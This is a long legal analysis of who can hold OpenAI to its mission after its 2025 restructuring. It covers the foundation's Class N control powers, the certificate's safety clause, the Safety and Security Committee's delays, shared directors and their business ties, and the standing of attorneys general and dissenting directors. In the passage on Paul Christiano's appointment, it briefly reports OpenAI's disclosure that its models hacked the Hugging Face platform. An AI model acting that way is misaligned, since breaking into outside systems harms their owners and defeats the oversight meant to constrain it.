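# Who can enforce OpenAI's mission against its for-profit company

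## OpenAI's structure and the obligations that could be enforced

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors in the subsidiary could earn no more than a fixed multiple of their investment. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the subsidiary's operating agreement, which placed the duty to the mission above any obligation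 to generate a profit.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation (here "the foundation"), and the business moved into OpenAI Group PBC ("the company"), a Delaware public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside their stockholders' financial interests. The change removed the caps on investors' returns and the general rule that the mission outranks profit. Narrower obligations remain, which different bodies owe to different people under different documents. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its mission in court must first choose which of these obligations to enforce.

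### Ownership and control

The foundation owns roughly a quarter of the company but controls it through Class N common stock, which only the foundation holds. These special shares carry the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. They also carry vetoes under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement of 27 October 2025 in which California set out its terms for not opposing the restructuring ("the California agreement"). The company needs the foundation's written approval to sell material assets, to create other shares that vote on directors, or to "amend any provision of Article III (Public Benefit)". The quoted words come from the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that ranks above its bylaws and its board's decisions, and Article III of that certificate contains the mission.

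Everyone else holds ordinary stock, which carries a share in the company's value. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. OpenAI describes all these holdings as the same type of traditional stock, but Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the certificate authorizes about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series.

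Later figures are incomplete. The foundation valued its stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) describes. By September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates and former OpenAI staff, put the value at close to $200 billion. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, held about 13% after paying the last $10 billion of a $30 billion investment on 1 October 2026, according to its results as the Chinese business site 每经网 reported them in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Microsoft still gave its stake as 27% in its annual report for fiscal 2026, as the Polish site CentrumXP reports in *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na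 współpracy z OpenAI*. However, the $135 billion value given with that percentage matches what Fortune reported at closing, so the percentage may also date from then. New investment usually dilutes existing holders, so the foundation's share has probably fallen below 26%.

The size of that share matters for control in one respect, because a two-thirds stockholder vote can also remove a director, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which draws on Article V of the certificate. Stockholders other than the foundation can remove at most a third of the board this way in any twelve months, and the foundation would choose the replacements. If votes are proportional to the stakes at closing, the foundation's 26% is too small to block a removal alone, but the other stockholders would need about 90% of their own shares to win without it.

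The foundation's board and the company's board have mostly the same members. At closing, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, was also a director of the company. Kolter chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. He attends the company's board meetings as an observer.

### Charities, companies, duties and standing

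A charity holds its property for a public purpose and has no owners. Its beneficiaries are usually too numerous and too loosely defined to police it themselves, so the law gives that job to the state's attorney general. The foundation is a charity under Delaware law with its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states are involved. California's claim does not depend on where the foundation incorporated. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that the state's attorney general may protect charitable assets that an out-of-state nonprofit has amassed in California, and the California agreement is based on the same view.

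Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013 for businesses that want to pursue a social purpose and still raise money from investors. Stockholders own the company, elect its directors unless the certificate provides otherwise, and share in its profits. The certificate must name one or more public benefits, and directors must balance these against other interests. That is a weaker duty than OpenAI describes when it says such a company has to advance its stated mission. An attorney general also lacks the general supervisory role over the company that charity law provides over the foundation.

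Directors of both the foundation and the company owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of people who manage something on behalf of others. The duty of loyalty requires them to act for the beneficiary rather than for themselves or a third party. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. A person who sits on both boards serves the foundation, its mission and the public when acting as a foundation director, but serves the company and its stockholders, subject to the balancing described below, when acting as a company director. A claimant therefore has to establish which role a director was acting in before asking whether the director acted wrongly.

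Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. Without a claimant who has standing, a court cannot remedy even a clear breach. OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit all of humanity, but under section 365(b) of Delaware's corporation law, the company's directors do not owe a person a duty merely because he or she has an interest in the stated public benefit. A ChatGPT user who believes the company has abandoned its mission therefore cannot sue its directors on that ground alone.

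### The obligations behind "the mission"

The oldest obligation is the foundation's charitable purpose, which is set out in its certificate of incorporation. The foundation's directors owe this duty to the foundation, the mission and the public, and the California agreement commits them to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission". It is also the least diluted obligation, because the directors do not have to weigh it against investors' interests. The duty covers both the foundation's grants and its use of its power over the company. Not For Private Gain concludes that an attorney general could, in principle, intervene if the foundation kept company directors in office who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

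Article III of the company's certificate states a public benefit identical to the foundation's mission, but the directors of the two organizations have different duties toward it. The foundation exists to carry out the mission, and its directors may pursue nothing at the mission's expense. The company has the mission as one purpose alongside making money, and two further rules determine what its directors must do about it.

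Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law imposes a balancing duty. Directors must run the company "in a manner that balances the stockholders' pecuniary interests", the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. The statute assigns no weights, so directors may give the mission a lot of weight or rather little. Section 365(b) protects them as long as their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. They owe the duty to the company and its stockholders, and stockholders who sue over it must together hold a minimum stake. Before the final deal, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* warned that the mission would keep its old priority only if the company's certificate said so explicitly.

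The safety clause in Article III of the certificate now requires the company's directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and bars them from considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The California agreement describes the clause in the same terms, and the Delaware attorney general listed the same requirement among the conditions that Delaware News (2025) published. Section 141(a) of the corporation law permits the clause by letting a certificate depart from the usual rules on how a board manages a company. Because the clause is part of the certificate, the directors owe this duty to the company and its stockholders. This is odd, because stockholders are the people best placed to complain of a breach in a corporate court, yet the clause bars directors from considering their financial interests.

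The promises to California and Delaware overlap but involve different parties. California's are in a signed agreement with the foundation (under its legal name, OpenAI, Inc.), and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general made hers conditions of a Statement of No Objection to the restructuring ("the Delaware statement"). Many of these promises require the company to act, for example by publishing a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. But the company did not sign the California agreement as a party, so a claim for breach would begin with the foundation.

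Finally, the California agreement calls for two contracts between the foundation and the company. One gives the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The other, a support and services agreement, requires the company to supply the foundation, free of charge, with the staff, research access and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The company owes these obligations to the foundation, which could presumably enforce them like any other party to a contract. OpenAI has published neither contract, as Not For Private Gain notes, so outsiders can say little more about them.

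Despite its name, the OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles, separate from the certificate of incorporation, and belongs to none of these categories. In it, OpenAI pledges to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI agreed with both states that the company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. According to Not For Private Gain, however, the pledge would legally bind the company only if it were part of the certificate, and it is not. A state might still rely on the pledge when arguing about what the company promised.

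### Why the category of a decision matters

Suppose the company's board is deciding whether to show more advertisements in ChatGPT. Advertising brings in revenue and may reduce users' privacy or trust. This is ordinary business, so the balancing duty applies, and directors may lawfully decide that the revenue justifies the harm. A critic could show that the decision was bad for the mission and still lose, because the directors were entitled to weigh other interests against it. The balancing duty probably governs lobbying too. Not For Private Gain regretted that the mission's priority does not explicitly extend to lobbying, since a company's commercial interest in weak regulation can conflict sharply with the public's interest in safe AI.

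Suppose the company has finished a model that could help an amateur attack a power grid, and its finance staff estimate that a six-month delay would cost a billion dollars. Under the safety clause, the directors must leave that cost out of their reasoning. The Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Evidence that the directors weighed lost sales at all would strongly support a claim that they broke the clause, and a critic would not have to show that they balanced safety and sales badly.

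Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. According to the California agreement, the certificate's clause covers all actions and decisions of the committee's members in that role, and the committee's remit includes safety processes "with respect to model development and deployment". "Development" should include training and internal testing as well as public release. But the full remit is in a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI has not published, and a question that never reaches the committee can still be a safety issue for the company's board. Some decisions have both a commercial and a safety side, such as whether to sign a contract with the Pentagon, whether to choose a cheaper model or one that is easier to monitor, and how much to spend on safety research. If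 the company treats such a decision as commercial, its directors will balance the mission against other interests, and people outside the company may never learn that they applied the weaker rule.

A plan to target advertisements at users in a mental health crisis would be hard to describe as purely commercial, particularly since OpenAI has promised California that it will keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and others. A claimant would have to argue that whether a decision is purely commercial depends on its content, not on which department made it. No court has yet ruled on this.

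### Proving a breach of "benefits all of humanity"

Even where the mission is the only permitted consideration, it is a poor standard for a judge to apply. No technology benefits every person alive, so benefiting "all of humanity" must allow for some people losing. It might mean that people gain on average, that the gains spread widely, or that humanity avoids catastrophe, and these readings can lead to different decisions about the same model. Because the mission concerns AGI, OpenAI could also argue that harm from a product short of AGI does not bear on it directly. That argument weakens as OpenAI's systems improve, and it would be hard to reconcile with a safety clause that applies to the whole enterprise today.

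The word "ensure" causes even more trouble. A director might sincerely believe that a slow and careful OpenAI would let a reckless competitor take the lead, so releasing a risky model early is the best way to make AGI go well. Another could reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Under the safety clause, both directors must consider the same question, but they are free to answer it differently.

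Directors could still consider money even though the clause excludes stockholders' interests. Fortune reported that when the restructuring closed, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, argued that the more the company succeeds, the more the foundation's stake will be worth and the more the foundation can spend on philanthropy. If revenue serves the mission, a director can consider revenue while claiming to consider only the mission. Taylor was describing the structure as a whole, not defending a release decision, but a director could use the same reasoning to defend one. If the clause allowed that reasoning, it would forbid almost nothing. To give the clause some effect, a court would have to reject the argument, at least where the supposed benefit to humanity is more income for the company.

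Outside evidence could narrow the mission's meaning. Frazier points out that courts in both California and Delaware may look beyond the text when deciding whether an organization has kept to its articles of incorporation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2019 that the goal was not to be the ones to build AGI but to make sure it goes well for the world, which helps a claimant who says that OpenAI should have held back. OpenAI's 2023 tax filing, the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The word "safely" and the remark about money favor a claimant, while "build" favors the company. Together, these statements would give a judge better arguments for each side but no single definition.

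Some lawyers want less of this discretion. Fried (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, objects to letting self-appointed guardians decide how much of investors' profit to give up for a mission. The one earlier experiment of this kind, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it, harmed investors and produced the opposite of what the guardians wanted, according to Fried. A single case from an ice cream company is weak evidence about AI laboratories, but Fried does identify a drawback of a vague mission, which is that whoever interprets it gains a great deal of power over other people's money.

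A claimant would do better to challenge how a decision was made than its effect on humanity. Minutes showing that directors delayed a safety test to meet a sales target would be evidence of a breach of the safety clause, whatever the model later did. So would releasing a model without the committee's approval, if the contract required it. Breaches of the specific promises to the states, such as the promise to publish a yearly report, are even easier to prove. But the clearest obligations are often the least important, and the company holds the documents that would show what directors considered.

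Each obligation also has its own possible enforcers. On paper they line up as follows.

| Obligation | The foundation | Attorneys general | Minority stockholders | Donors and the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation's charitable purpose | Owes it | Yes, under charity law | No | Contested |
| Company's public benefit and balancing duty | Yes, as stockholder or by replacing directors | Mainly through the foundation | Yes, with a large enough stake | No |
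| Safety clause | Yes, through its committee or by replacing directors | Through the foundation and the 2025 agreements | Probably, but untested | No |
| Promises to the two states | Owes them | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Contracts between foundation and company | Yes, as a party | Through the foundation | No | Probably not |

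## The OpenAI Foundation: its powers over the company and its reasons not to use them

Unlike most parties who might hold OpenAI to its mission, the foundation would not have to persuade a judge. Its board can refuse consent to a sale of the business or replace the company's directors, and one of its committees can stop the release of a model. But by September 2026, nine of the foundation board's eleven members were also directors of the company.

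### What the foundation can do

The foundation's mildest power is asking questions. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus any further material they get on safety and security. The foundation's board can also call on the company's research, models and employees through the support and services agreement. The foundation can do all this without suspecting wrongdoing, but much of this access is little help if managers keep important information from the company's directors. Helen Toner, who sat on the nonprofit's board until November 2023, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

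The Safety and Security Committee can go further and halt a release without a vote of the full board. To use this power, it mainly needs enough technical knowledge to see when it should step in. However, its contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and OpenAI has not published what that practice was. If the committee used to review only major launches, the company could argue that it needs no approval for a training run or an internal test.

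The full board decides whether the foundation consents to six kinds of corporate action. These are asset sales, new voting shares (except Class B common stock issued in acquisitions), changes to Article III, amendments to the corporate governance guidelines, new issues of Class N stock, and changes to the certificate or bylaws that particularly harm the foundation as holder of Class N stock. Refusing is easy, because the foundation only has to withhold a signature. But these vetoes mainly protect the foundation's position in the structure. The company needs none of these consents to release a model, sign a contract with the Pentagon or order billions of dollars' worth of chips.

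Removing directors is the foundation's most powerful step. OpenAI says the foundation can replace the company's directors "at any time". Not For Private Gain points out that the foundation's board can do this by its own vote, whereas the other stockholders would have to organize a stockholder vote. If all eleven foundation directors attend and a simple majority is enough, six people can replace the company's entire board. The new directors could then cancel a launch or rewrite the company's safety rules. They would owe the same duties as the old ones, so on ordinary business they would still have to balance the mission against stockholders' interests.

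The power to replace directors now matters more because dismissing the chief executive has become harder. A simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. Bylaws that the company adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of its nonemployee directors, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) describes the analysis. If the company's board consists only of the nine shared directors, eight of them are not employees, and any three of the eight could keep Altman in his job unless the foundation removed them first.

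The foundation can also go to court. As a stockholder, it could bring a derivative suit (a claim on the company's behalf) against directors who broke the balancing duty or the safety clause. As holder of the Class N stock and a party to the two contracts, it could sue the company directly for ignoring a consent right or the committee's approval right. The foundation's board would have to authorize the suit and produce evidence of a breach. A judge could then block a release or order the company to provide the staff it had promised.

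### Why a controller rarely needs a court

A lawsuit over the mission would be slow, and judges defer to directors who make informed and disinterested decisions. The foundation can instead replace directors simply because it distrusts them. The new directors would control the company's records and legal claims, so they could sue the old directors in the company's name. A court would still be useful if the old directors refused to leave, or if managers were about to release a model without the committee's approval and there was no time to install a new board.

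Delaware law puts some limits on a controlling stockholder. In a 2024 decision about the retailer Sears Hometown, the state's Court of Chancery held that a controlling stockholder who votes to change a company's course must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. The court still upheld the controller's removal of two directors, because he honestly believed that their plan would destroy value. If the foundation removed directors for putting sales ahead of safety, its reason would be different, but it would be based on the company's own certificate of incorporation. Minority stockholders could challenge the removal, though they would probably lose if the foundation had a documented safety concern.

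A small number of lawsuits would therefore prove little about the foundation's diligence. Removing directors, refusing consent or delaying models would be better evidence, but only model delays are publicly known.

### The committee's record

Kolter described those delays in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes. Many other times, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and waiting for the answers had also delayed the model. Kolter said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

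This testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the restructuring closed because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Two formal delays are some evidence, but they would be better evidence if OpenAI disclosed which models were involved, how long the delays lasted and what the committee was worried about. Kolter has led the committee since 2024, so either request for a delay may predate the present structure. A few days' wait for a missing test result would show that the committee reviews the material it receives, while a two-month wait during which a competitor launched first would show that it can cost the company real money. The absence of pushback fits short delays better, although it could also mean that managers accept the committee's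 authority.

The informal delays may be the more useful part of Kolter's testimony. If OpenAI cannot release a model until the committee finishes its review, the committee can delay the release by waiting for an answer to a question, without accusing the company of anything.

Taylor's testimony at the same trial is less reassuring. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A foundation without researchers can still supervise a company that employs them, and Taylor also testified that the nonprofit's board controls both organizations, according to California Insider. But Taylor, who chairs both boards, described ensuring safety as the company's job, even though the two states had insisted that a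 committee of the foundation oversee it. The OpenAI Foundation's website also presents it largely as a grantmaker, with programs in life sciences, AI resilience and civil society.

### November 2023

The nonprofit's board has used its strongest power once, under the old structure. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They alleged that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no details, as Fortune (2023) reported. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know about the meeting beforehand. The other directors also removed him from the board, and he quit the company.

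Removing Altman was legally an ordinary act for a charity's board, and no court overturned it. Schizer testified at the Musk trial that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of such a board's most important responsibilities, and that it may properly fire one who is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reports. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

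Altman's dismissal lasted only five days. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, tried to bring him and Brockman back, and the board replaced her within a weekend. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that he had offered to create an AI project for the two men and any employees who left with them (*Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony*, 2026). Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Many also had money at stake, because a tender offer was under way for investors to buy employees' shares. Altman returned. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed.

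Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog by legal scholars, calls the episode the structure's first stress test and blames pressure from Microsoft for the result. That account omits the employees, and Nadella's offer would have been worth little without them. Some testimony at the trial blamed bad legal advice, but the experts in Atkins (2026), *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, thought poor governance was the more likely cause. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had explained its reasons and had a successor ready, but it would still have had no legal right to make people work for OpenAI. Altman conceded in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that the board's legal power to fire him had not quite worked in practice.

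The same thing could happen again if the foundation replaced the company's directors over a safety dispute. Employees could resign and investors could withhold money until the old directors came back. The foundation would also have far more to lose than in 2023. Reuters put the nonprofit's stake at about 2% that year, as Not For Private Gain notes, though the nonprofit also had a right to profits above the investors' caps. It now owns roughly a quarter of a much more valuable company, so a walkout would destroy much of its endowment. Delaying a single model carries much less risk, which may be why the committee has been willing to do it.

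### Nine directors on two boards

Only Kolter and Paul Christiano sit on the foundation's board but not on the company's. To get six votes to remove the company's directors, they would need the support of four colleagues who sit on both boards. Those four would have to condemn decisions they had helped make, or at least had not stopped.

Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions and later worked on AI safety for the US government. The foundation appointed him on 9 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had promised both states a second foundation-only director by a deadline that was then seven weeks away.

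Whether it kept that promise depends partly on the wording. Delaware requires the foundation to have "at least two directors", including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Christiano clearly satisfies that condition. The California agreement instead requires that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the foundation's board (NFP refers to the nonprofit). If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, one of the original members had to give up a seat on the company's board, and none did. OpenAI's own description supports this reading, since it said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the foundation's board. Christiano qualifies if "current" means anyone in office when the year ended.

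*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, but only just. A judge would probably agree, because the promise was meant to give the foundation another director with no duties to investors, and a newcomer may be more independent than someone who has spent years on the company's board. But the choice left a larger share of the foundation's directors on both boards. Moving one of the eight original directors off the company's board would have left six of eight, or 75%, on both. Instead, OpenAI added two shared directors in July 2026 and then Christiano, which left nine of eleven, or 82%.

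### Directors' outside interests

Many of the shared directors have business reasons to want OpenAI to grow. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten foundation directors in early September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors who joined in July, lead the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. Altman owns stakes in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

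Some of these ties are more serious than others. A bank that uses OpenAI's models can switch to another supplier, and a delayed release would barely affect it. Altman owns about a third of Helion, a nuclear fusion startup that has been in talks to sell electricity to OpenAI, and his stake is worth around $1.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *OpenAI Report Card* says that about two months after the California agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held personal stakes. It puts Altman's holdings in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Helion and Cerebras would both benefit if OpenAI used more computing power, so a director with a stake in either might hurt his own investments by voting to pause a training run.

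*OpenAI Report Card* calls this pattern self-dealing. Ownership alone does not prove that charge, which depends on whether the interested directors took part in the decisions and whether OpenAI paid a fair price. According to Tech Brew, Altman's lawyers have described the allegations that Musk's lawyer made while questioning Altman as unsubstantiated. But even if the contracts are fair, these holdings weaken the foundation's power over the company, because people who must judge whether OpenAI is moving too fast own shares in businesses that profit when it speeds up.

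OpenAI's leaders have taken such conflicts seriously when a rival was involved. According to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me,’ OpenAI’s Greg Brockman*, Brockman testified that he had favored removing D'Angelo, or at least excluding him from some decisions, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT in early 2023. D'Angelo stayed on the board.

The California agreement requires that most of the company's directors be independent, with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets that test. If every tie on the list counted against a director, only three of the nine shared directors would pass: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. A majority is five, so the company can comply only by treating at least two of the directors with ties as independent. OpenAI already calls Taylor, D'Angelo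 and Ogunlesi independent in its description of its structure.

### The foundation's money and staff

Even a director with no outside investments would have to think about the foundation's own wealth, which consists almost entirely of its $167 billion stake in OpenAI. A 10% fall in the company's value at the end of 2025 would have taken some $14 billion off the equity alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). A director who cares only about humanity could still conclude that keeping the share price high to fund medical research would do more good than delaying a model to prevent harm.

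The warrant adds a more specific incentive, because it pays nothing unless the share price rises at least tenfold, and pays more the further the price goes beyond that point. The equity at closing implied a company value of about $500 billion, so OpenAI would have to be worth about $5 trillion before the warrant paid anything. The warrant could therefore pay a great deal if a gamble succeeded, but nothing if OpenAI grew steadily to half that size. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this could lead the foundation to favor speed when the public needs caution, and could bias the committee's decisions on releasing models.

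The foundation's wealth also gives it one reason to be careful, since a catastrophe that ruined OpenAI would ruin the foundation's endowment too. But this reason applies only to dangers that would hurt OpenAI financially. If a product harms people who cannot trace the harm to OpenAI or make the company pay, the foundation's stake may keep its value.

The foundation seems to have few people of its own to weigh such risks. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported Kolter's testimony that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but those people work for the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence by September 2026 that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to run its grant programs. The foundation had also not appointed a chief executive. The committee's members are part-time directors who rely on the company's employees to tell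 them what those employees have built.

Altman said at the trial that the nonprofit had no full-time employees for so long because its main source of funding was equity it could not easily sell, and it had no access to assets until very recently, according to Daily Journal. That may explain the years before the restructuring, but a foundation that now approves $1 billion in grants can pay for a dozen analysts and an independent lawyer. The support and services agreement also obliges the company to lend the foundation staff without charge. Borrowed employees would know the systems well but would depend on the company for their careers, so the foundation would need to hire at least some people of its own.

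### OpenAI's case for shared directors

OpenAI says it put the same people on both boards so that the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success "advance together", and to "avoid fragmented governance". A reasonable argument for this is that directors who oversee the business every month know far more about it than a separate charity board that meets occasionally, and they can raise the mission before a decision rather than complain afterward. Toner's account of learning about ChatGPT from social media shows what can happen when a board is cut off from the business. The 2023 crisis was also a conflict between a charity's board and the people running its company, and shared directors make a repeat less likely. Taylor told the court that the mission is still "front-and-center" and that the new company can attract a wide range of investors, which he thinks makes the mission more likely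 to succeed.

The need for information justifies some overlap between the boards, but not nine directors out of eleven. Kolter gets the company's papers and attends its meetings without being a company director. If observers can learn what they need this way, more of the foundation's directors could be observers too. The other argument for overlap is that shared directors carry the mission into the company, but the only public evidence of the foundation restraining the company comes from the committee, whose chair cannot serve on the company's board. Shared directors may have stopped harmful plans in private, but OpenAI has not published an example.

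Sharing directors also weakens the Foundation's power to remove them. That power disciplines the company's board only if the Foundation's directors are willing to use it. When the two boards have nearly the same members, it mainly protects the existing directors from other stockholders. Not For Private Gain makes this point about the Class N stock, and cites Financial Times reporting that in early 2025 OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, partly to defend against a takeover bid by Musk.

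Annual training under the California agreement is meant to manage the conflict by teaching the shared directors to keep their duties to each board separate. The company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel provide the training. It may help an honest director who has lost track of which board they are serving, but it does little for one who has several hours of company business on the agenda and no separate adviser to consult about the foundation's interests.

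### After a stock market listing

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees in August 2026 that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Under the California agreement, the foundation keeps control as long as it holds Class N stock, however much of the equity it owns and whether or not the company is public. Stock exchanges already list companies whose founders hold special voting shares, so the Class N powers should survive a listing unless the foundation agrees to give them up.

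The agreement leaves that choice to the foundation's board. Investors or their bankers could ask for weaker Class N rights as a condition of a successful offering, and the nine shared directors would respond on behalf of both the foundation and the company. The foundation would have to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a material reduction in those rights. The committee's approval right is in a separate contract, which could survive even if the Class N stock did not, but that contract is between the two organizations that share these directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both sets of rights will remain in force after a listing.

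Dilution is a slower threat. The company raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of it went into new shares, the foundation's stake fell to about 22.3%. Removing a company director against the foundation's wishes would then take the votes of about 86% of the other stockholders' shares, down from 90% at closing. That figure would fall further if the company issued new shares in a public offering or the foundation sold shares to pay for grants. The existing limits on such removals would still apply, but directors who knew large investors could remove them might become more cautious about defending an expensive delay.

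### Could one foundation director sue alone?

If most of the board will not act, Kolter, Christiano or any other dissenting director might want to go to court without the majority. Because the foundation is a Delaware corporation, a director could inspect its books and records for purposes related to the role. If the board refused, the director could ask a court to order access, but suing over a breach of the mission would be harder.

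In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director bring a derivative suit. Judges had created such suits to ensure that wrongs to a corporation could be remedied, and the court saw no need to extend them to directors when stockholders could already sue. The foundation has no stockholders, because its original certificate formed it as a non-stock corporation (OpenAI, 2017). A dissenting director could therefore argue that the reasoning in *Schoon* does not apply, and that directors of a charity resemble trustees, who traditionally can sue their fellow trustees to protect a charitable trust. The other directors would reply that a remedy already exists because the attorney general can sue for the charity. Under the reasoning in *Schoon*, that reply would probably win in Delaware.

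California law is more favorable to a lone director who wants to sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state's supreme court allowed a minority of a charity's trustees to sue the majority for diverting its assets from their charitable purpose. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code now lets directors sue over a breach of charitable trust. But that section covers nonprofits formed under California law, and the foundation is a Delaware corporation. Courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes between a corporation and its directors. A dissenting director would have to persuade a California judge that the case was about charitable property in California rather than such a dispute, and no court has decided that question for OpenAI.

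A director who sued might also lose the board seat that gives them the right to sue, since the other directors could remove them, as Brockman's colleagues removed him in 2023. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a director who loses office after filing such a case may continue it, but a Delaware court would not have to follow that rule. Even if the director won, the remedy would be limited, because a judge is more likely to order the foundation's board to reconsider a decision than to choose new directors for the company. A dissenting director would usually do better to write down the objection, insist on a recorded vote and take the evidence to an attorney general, who can investigate without the board's permission.

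## State attorneys general and charity law

The elected attorneys general of Delaware and California have standing to enforce the foundation's charitable purpose. Either could act on evidence from a dissenting director without owning OpenAI stock or sitting on either board. Courts developed this enforcement power mainly to deal with people who stole or misspent a charity's money, whereas OpenAI's critics mostly worry about how a company that the foundation controls, but owns less than half of, builds and releases its models.

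### Why charities answer to a public officer

The foundation has no owners to sue on its behalf, and its beneficiaries are all of humanity. Letting every beneficiary sue would mean one person could go to court to stop a model's release while another tried to speed it up, and settling with either would leave billions of others who could sue. But if nobody could sue, the directors could ignore the mission.

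English law let the Crown's attorney general sue on the public's behalf, and the American states inherited the practice. When the Delaware Department of Justice finished reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, it said that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and that in OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity". The attorney general is elected by the voters of Delaware, a state of about a million people, and can also decide not to sue. If the office thinks a breach would cost too much to pursue, few other people can take over the case.

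### The standard in Delaware

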